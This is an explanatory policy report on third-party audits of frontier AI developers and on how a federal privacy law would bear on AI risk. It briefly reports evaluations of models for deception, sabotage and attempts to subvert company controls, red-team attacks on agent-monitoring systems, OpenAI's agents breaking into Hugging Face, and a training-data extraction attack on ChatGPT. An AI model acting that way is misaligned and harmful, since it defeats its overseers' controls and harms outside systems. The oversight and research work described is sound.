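At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those with greater access worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes did not name them. Some of the better-known work was evaluation rather than auditing. For example, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research* page. Such tests can uncover a dangerous tendency in a model but reveal little about how its developer would respond.

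METR has come closer to auditing. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from its previous review, for which METR had seen five redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both the original and the updated review and explained how they differed.

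METR had deeper access but less freedom to publish in a broader exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This arrangement probably persuaded developers to share more, but they could also have used it to keep an embarrassing fact out of the public report.

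Reviewers working inside the companies have found problems they could hardly have found from outside. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Access is of limited use to auditors without enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

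### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and sees much of what an employee sees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but the two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Otherwise, Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same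 risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted text. This is an improvement on terms that let the company approve each disclosure. But METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

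OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, with narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
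- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

This is much less than employee-level access. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

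*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for what Apollo and Transluce may publish about OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved such models.

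In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to tell an assessor about a problem.

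OpenAI's programme is still worth having because the assessors are credible, they will examine evidence that no outsider could otherwise see, and Apollo has promised to publish the questions it could not answer. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is a central part of an audit. METR's assignment covers only one training run, so it could easily miss a monitoring gap elsewhere, like the one discovered after the Hugging Face attack.

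### Can anyone audit without an agreed standard?

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules. Frontier AI has no comparable rules, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has produced sufficiently detailed criteria that everyone accepts. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but specify little of its content.

In the worked example, the auditor found that the safeguards blocked 97% of requests, but the auditor had no standard for deciding whether that was enough. Using the company's own promise as the standard would give companies a reason to promise less, because the same safeguards would pass if the developer had promised 95% and fail if it had promised 99%.

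Even the rules for auditors are unsettled. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a common way to describe levels of access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers how evaluators should work, such as by disclosing conflicts of interest, but not how safe a model should be.

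Supporters of auditing reply that standards form through practice. Auditors who visit several companies can compare them and spread the better methods. Brundage and colleagues expect early habits of access and disclosure to shape later regulation. Waiting also carries risks. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

This reply is convincing for questions of fact. An auditor needs no outside standard to check whether a company ran the tests it described, or whether its monitoring covers every agent. After a few such audits, regulators would know which practices are feasible and could require them of every developer. Writing detailed rules first could be worse, because developers would optimise for tests that may soon be out of date. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in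 2026* (2026) notes that it is already hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want.

The reply is much weaker on how much risk is acceptable. Auditors can learn what companies do, but common practice is a poor guide if every company is careless. Some people have proposed that governments set the maximum risk and let private bodies work out how developers can stay below it. Until someone sets such a limit, auditors can at least publish the measured result next to the company's promise, so that readers can judge whether the measured 97% is good enough and whether the company should have promised more than 95%.

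## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

OpenAI chose its four assessors, gave them their assignments and agreed with them on what they could publish. An auditor on such terms benefits from being lenient, because the company can replace one who writes a harsh report, and its competitors may avoid that auditor too. An auditor can be lenient without taking bribes or lying, for example by accepting a doubtful explanation or leaving the hardest test until there is no time for it.

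The pressure is greater in a small market. An auditor with fifteen equal clients loses about 7% of its income when one leaves, while an auditor with five loses 20%. A non-profit evaluator that works for free is also under pressure, because it still needs the company's permission to see the next model.

In most audit markets, the audited company hires its auditor directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no exceptions when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors have a reputation to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the new audit bills, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's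 accounts. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them. Enron's losses also eventually became impossible to hide, whereas an AI developer with weak safeguards may go for years without a visible accident, and during that time a lenient auditor looks as good as a strict one.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

Reformers have proposed or tried seven main remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
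|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | A regulator or a lottery picks the auditor, so the company cannot shop for a lenient one | It needs several auditors who can all do the job |
| Payment from a common pool | Companies pay into a fund, and the fund pays the auditors | A company can still offer favours on the side |
| Fixed fee | The regulator sets a price that covers a proper audit | Nobody knows the right price for a new kind of work |
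| Repeat checks | A second team redoes a random sample of the work | The second team may be lenient too |
| Rotation | An auditor has to leave a client after a set number of years | The successor has to learn the company from scratch |
| Cooling-off period | People who move between auditor and client have to wait before working on the other side | It shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Supervisor of auditors | A separate body decides who may audit, inspects their work and fines them | It needs enough skill to recognise a bad audit |

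After the Enron scandal, the United States created a supervisor for auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that can decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The act funded the board through a levy on listed companies so that it would not depend on the audit firms it inspects. Congress also limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients, but companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

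### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the other remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, based on pollution measurements from three visits by the auditor. Plants hired and paid their auditors, under rules that were strict on paper. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

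Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 plants for new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones, and the experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
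- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

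The colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors, and found widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

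Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the drop was not simply due to more honest auditors signing up for the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

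The regulator's penalties probably explain why pollution fell without many more plants meeting the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, much stronger than the reason they gave other plants.

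Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated the checks. Auditors chosen by the firms they audit would also still want a reputation for leniency, to win the next contract. Certification and rotation had already been in force for years, so they were not enough by themselves.

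The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warned that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to approve a similar reform in 2012. In January 2015 it introduced random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research.

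### From factories to AI developers

The most useful finding for AI is that the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed. Regulators may not need unusually principled auditors if they can stop the audited company from rewarding leniency. But the Gujarat rules relied on conditions that frontier AI lacks.

Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, and several already work with the companies. Suppose four are qualified and two have a conflict of interest with a developer. A lottery between the other two would give the developer an even chance of guessing its next auditor, and it could try to please both. A public body could still choose the auditor, which would at least prevent the developer from dismissing one after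 a bad report.

Frequent rotation would also waste auditing time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. If an AI auditor needs three months to understand a developer's systems, it would spend a quarter of a one-year term learning them, but only about 6% of a four-year term.

A common pool would be easier to arrange, because there are few companies to collect from and they could easily afford the audits between them. Ten audits a year would cost $10 million, assuming $1 million each, the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderate-assurance audit. That equals CAISI's annual budget but is a small expense for leading developers. Whoever runs the pool would also have to guarantee auditors access, because developers could still withhold documents even if they couldn't withhold payment.

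Repeat checks suit factual claims. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's safeguards block 97% of harmful requests, but the true figure is 85%. If a second team sent 100 new requests to the same version, it would expect about 15 to get through instead of 3, so even this small check would usually expose the error. But both teams would need the same version, and developers change their models often. Repeat checks are also much less useful for judgements, such as whether managers took a warning seriously enough.

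Checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If a supervisor rechecks one audit in five, an auditor with two clients has a 64% chance of getting through the year without a check, compared with less than 4% for an auditor with 15 clients. The supervisor of a small AI market should therefore recheck part of every audit. It could also have a developer plant a known flaw, such as a disabled filter on one internal system, and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this kind of test.

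A body like the PCAOB would suit a market with few auditors better than a lottery would, because it can inspect auditors however few there are. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but note that in the United States reports did not stay reliable without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

Making audits more honest may change little if a bad result has no consequences. In Gujarat the law set a limit for each pollutant, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Frontier AI has no comparable limits, and the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even on the main risks, so a truthful report may not lead to any penalty.

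### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares groups' pass rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio between them.

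*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, confirmed only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Eleven employers had published both. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after somebody applies, so the figures may not represent the whole city.

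The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others could decide for themselves that the law did not cover theirs. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers called the absence of a report "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell from it whether the employer is breaking the law.

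Employers also had a financial reason to hide bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published report with a low ratio could be used against the employer in a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below four-fifths. The most likely explanation is that employers withheld the worst reports, though *Null Compliance* cannot prove it. If they did, the published reports make hiring software look better than it is.

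The city did little to correct this. It had no central collection of reports, and its consumer and worker protection department waited for complaints from candidates, who usually could not know that an employer owed them an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's account of the review, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), gives some of the reasons. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in 32 companies' published audits, in which the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations.

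According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A supervisor of frontier AI auditors could fail in the same way. Hiring audits are fairly simple, and an untrained official could overlook far more in a frontier audit.

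The law did create work for a new group of auditors, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Scope should also be less of a problem for frontier AI, because developers have less room to exempt themselves from laws that define them by computing power and revenue, and a regulator could list the few large developers by name.

Companies would still have an incentive to hide a bad report. The simplest remedy is for the auditor to send its full findings directly to the regulator, as Gujarat's auditors did, instead of leaving publication to the company. Protecting companies from lawsuits based on their own audits would also encourage disclosure, but it could leave people who were harmed without useful evidence.

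### Audit rules in new laws and bills

Legislators removed compulsory audits from California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so officials in both states rely more on what developers report about themselves. The lack of standards was a reason to delay requiring audits, but without a requirement, few organisations have a reason to train auditors. New York City's experience suggests that even a badly enforced law can create a market for auditors.

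Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315. According to the Transparency Coalition, the act requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and also covers the auditor's access, how long the results are kept and what is published. The developer must arrange the audit. If it also picks and pays the auditor, Illinois will have repeated the basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The rules on access and publication would make false claims easier to detect, but the auditor would still have a reason to be lenient.

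In 2026 California began to regulate the auditors instead. S.B. 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check developers. A.B. 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Together the acts give California something like the PCAOB's control over who may audit. A register can exclude incompetent auditors, but those on it may still want to please their clients. Under Virginia's H.B. 797, a legislative commission is to recommend how the state should license IVOs, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

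The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of models, which is narrower than an audit of the whole company. The developer appoints the evaluators, who must be independent and qualified, and includes any reports they produce in its own report on the model to the EU's AI Office. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one on the risk in question, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may also fail to appoint anyone because it offers low pay or strict secrecy terms, so the AI Office should ask what it offered.

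In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationwide. Its sponsors are Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who also wrote the draft Great American AI Act. An independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports this requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. The company had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal mandate for outside assessment.

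OpenAI's support makes a federal requirement more likely, but it doesn't settle how independent the auditors would be. Under the bill, auditors would have to judge whether a company's precautions are sufficient, as well as check the facts. Without an agreed limit on risk, a lenient verdict would be hard to disprove. The financial stakes are also much higher than for a textile plant in Gujarat, since an unfavourable verdict could put pressure on a developer to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Congress could reduce the temptation to be lenient by having a public body assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers and receive their findings at the same time as the company.

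## Why is a federal privacy law proposed as a response to AI risk?

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular kinds of data, such as credit reports, driving records and video rental records. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) names eight such laws and points out that all of them let states set stricter rules. Fitzgerald is deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

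States have filled part of the gap. By June 2026, 22 of them had enacted general privacy laws, according to *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (Goodloe, 2026). Goodloe represents the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In the other 28 states, a company not covered by the sector laws can do almost anything with personal data that isn't deceptive or unfair.

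AI gives companies new uses for this data. They can train models on it and use those models to decide who gets a loan or to infer things that people never disclosed. At a House hearing in June 2026, Fitzgerald said that AI was "turbocharging" companies' ability to make such inferences, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). A privacy law could cover all these uses without mentioning AI, whatever the size of the model.

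### How would a privacy law reach AI?

Data minimisation is the most important mechanism, and its effect depends on what a company has to justify. Maryland lets a company collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product the customer asked for. Fitzgerald gives the example of the apps she must install to see her eight-year-old son's soccer schedule. An app doesn't need a family's location history to display a schedule, so under Maryland's rule its owner could not collect that data and use it to train a model.

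Connecticut's weaker rule let a company collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes it had disclosed. Under such a rule, the app's owner can add "training AI models" to its privacy policy and then collect enough data to train them. Connecticut's attorney general called this an "exploitable standard" and recommended Maryland's version.

Even the stricter rule would still allow a lot of AI training. A chatbot company can argue that it needs customers' conversations to improve the service they asked for. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill from 2022, would have let companies reuse lawfully collected data to improve the product they had collected it for. If the product is a general-purpose model, that could cover most training on conversations. American privacy laws also generally exempt public information, and developers take much of their training data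 from public web pages. A similar federal law would therefore restrict training on app data far more than training on the open web.

The same principle can limit the personal information a finished model uses about the person talking to it. From January 2027, operators of companion chatbots in New York may not use personal information about a minor from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). This restriction leaves less information that could be used to exploit a lonely teenager, but it also prevents the chatbot from detecting that the teenager is getting worse from one day to the next.

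Many privacy laws also give people rights over automated decisions. Nineteen states let consumers opt out of some kinds of profiling, which is automated analysis that predicts things such as a person's health or finances. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) reports that the SECURE Data Act, introduced by House Republicans in April 2026, would create a similar national right, but only for significant decisions made without human review or involvement. A lender could avoid the rule by having an employee glance at each refusal. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap.

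Colorado's new law on automated decisions will instead require companies, from January 2027, to give people information after an unfavourable decision on matters such as a job, a loan or housing, according to Blank Rome. This is probably more useful than an opt-out, because few people know in advance that an automated decision will go against them.

According to Fitzgerald, 19 of the 22 state privacy laws require companies to assess whether a risky use of data does consumers more good than harm. These are the kind of impact assessments a bank might carry out on lending software, and they have the same strengths and limits.

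Privacy proposals also target data brokers, which sell information about people who are not their customers. AI makes brokers' files more valuable because it can connect scattered records and draw conclusions from them. The SECURE Data Act would set up a register of brokers but define a broker as a company that gets at least half its revenue from such sales. A company that earned $400 million of its $1 billion revenue this way would not have to register, though a much smaller one that earned $20 million of $30 million would. California goes further by letting residents use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data.

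### Can a company delete someone from a trained model?

All 22 state laws give people a right to have their data deleted. A company can find and remove a person's record in a database, but a trained model has no such record. Training on each text slightly changes a very large number of weights, and each weight reflects a very large number of texts, so nobody can identify the weights that hold one person's address.

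A language model may reveal personal information from its training data, such as someone's address. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model sometimes began reproducing its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 of queries. OpenAI could block that request, but this would not remove the data from the model.

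The only certain way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a faster way. A developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the small model that was trained on it. The method was 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.4 times faster on a large collection of images.

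The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Suppose a developer divides its data into 20 parts and receives 100 deletion requests, each for a record in a random part. The share of parts it can expect to retrain is

1 − (19/20)^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The developer would have to rebuild nearly everything. A popular chatbot could receive 100 requests in an hour, so the developer would have to collect requests for months and then retrain once. Frontier developers also want one large model, because many small models trained on separate data usually perform worse.

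Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. These are much cheaper, but the information may survive. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models treated with methods designed to keep them useful retained on average 21% of the information meant to be removed. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. The treatment had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid most of it. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed models would have greatly underestimated how much information could be recovered after compression.

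### What FTC deletion orders have achieved

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has avoided this problem by ordering companies to delete whole models. The AI Now Institute notes that the FTC has done this when companies trained algorithms on illegally collected data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the owner of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

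In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms it had built with data from children under 13 it had signed up for a diet app without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos and related algorithms after its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

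A deletion order takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, which a small fine may not do. But these models were narrow and fairly cheap to replace. The order probably did little harm to Everalbum, which had already closed its app and become Paravision, a face recognition company that said its latest model used none of the app's photos.

The same penalty would be far more severe for a frontier developer. One unlawful data set could make up a thousandth of the training data for a model that cost $100 million, and a regulator might hesitate to destroy the whole model. A credible threat could still make developers check their data before training, when unlawful data is easy to remove. The remedy is also spreading. New York's companion chatbot law will let the state's attorney general ask for the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

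### What has happened in Europe?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Unlike most American laws, it covers personal data that is already public. A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. Economists have studied the regulation's effects on business in some detail.

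*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the European companies reduced the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15%. The researchers estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is good evidence that a privacy law can reduce how much data companies hold. But the researchers couldn't tell from these records whether the data companies would otherwise have kept was sensitive or trivial, or whether anyone was safer without it.

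The GDPR also put smaller suppliers at a disadvantage at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, that each one used. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. The market also became 17% more concentrated, as Google and Facebook increased their shares. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. Websites may have cut back because they feared fines, then returned to their old suppliers when few fines came. If so, the effect of a privacy law depends heavily on enforcement.

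Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found greater harm in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of them to exit. The number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that exited had few users, but the fall in new apps is more worrying because some of the missing apps might have become popular. The study mainly compares the periods before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018, so other changes in the store around that time may explain part of the fall.

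These studies measure business activity much better than they measure harm. For example, their data include apps that close but not cases where a stalker fails to find an address. The studies support the claim that privacy rules have economic costs, but they can't show whether the benefits are greater.

### European cases against AI developers

European authorities have used the GDPR against AI companies, with mixed results. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month, then restored it after giving users more information and a way to object to their data being used for training. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

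Meta's case tested whether a developer needs people's permission to train on what they post. In 2024 Meta paused plans to use Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator raised concerns. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interest instead of consent, but that regulators could order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta's training, and Meta went ahead a few days later. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that even a strict privacy law may allow large-scale training if people can opt out.

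European privacy law has been harder to enforce against Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photos from the web so that police could identify people by their faces. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. The Dutch authority acknowledged that earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour. Clearview has no office in the European Union and has disputed that the GDPR applies to it. A US federal law could be more effective against such a company because American courts can easily reach its offices and bank accounts.

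### Which AI risks would a privacy law reduce?

Privacy law bears directly on surveillance, because a face search engine cannot work without images of faces. In 2022, for example, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States, in a settlement under an Illinois law on biometric data. Privacy law also bears directly on leaks like the one Nasr and colleagues demonstrated, since a model can't repeat an address that was never in its training data.

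A privacy law can address discrimination by requiring assessments, prohibiting unfair uses of data and giving people a way to challenge decisions. But limiting data doesn't reliably prevent discrimination. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's race may still use their postcode, which can correlate closely with race. The lender also needs data on race to discover the problem. The 2022 federal bill allowed companies to use data to test themselves for discrimination, and any new law would need a similar exception.

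A privacy law would affect personalised fraud less directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. For some of them, an AI system researched the person online and wrote a personal message. Of the people who received one of these messages, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who received ordinary phishing emails. Emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate, but took much more work.

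This study shows how cheap good phishing has become, but it is weaker evidence for a privacy law. The AI's emails may have been better written as well as more personal, so the personal details may not explain the whole gap. The system also found those details on public pages, which American privacy bills mostly exempt. Tighter rules for data brokers would keep some information from criminals, such as home addresses and relatives' names, but not what people publish about themselves.

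Studies disagree about how much personal data helps chatbots persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or the model. When GPT-4 knew basic facts such as its opponent's age and political party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates with a human. Without those facts, it did not clearly outperform humans. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade had a much larger effect. The second study is far bigger and covers more models, so limiting personal data would probably do little to reduce political persuasion by chatbots. It might still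 matter when a companion chatbot has months of intimate conversations to draw on, which neither experiment tested.

Foreign intelligence services can use personal data to find people to blackmail or follow. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) bought records on American service members for as little as 12 cents each. At the June 2026 hearing, Representative Kevin Mullin said foreign adversaries had legally bought location data that could be used to track troops (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*).

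Since 2024 a narrower federal law has prohibited brokers from selling sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* reports that the new bill would also require companies to disclose flows of data to these countries. A hostile intelligence service can still buy the data through a front company in another country, or steal it. If companies collected less sensitive data, it would be harder to buy or steal.

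A federal privacy law is only weakly linked to the risks of biological weapons and loss of control. A model that helps someone grow a virus draws on scientific papers and laboratory protocols, which the law would not restrict. The law's duty to keep personal data secure would not cover model weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main failures were in isolation and monitoring, which better privacy rules would not have corrected. A very strict law could slow the training of all large models by making data scarce, but it would slow harmless ones, such as translation models, as much as dangerous ones.

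### The case for and against including it

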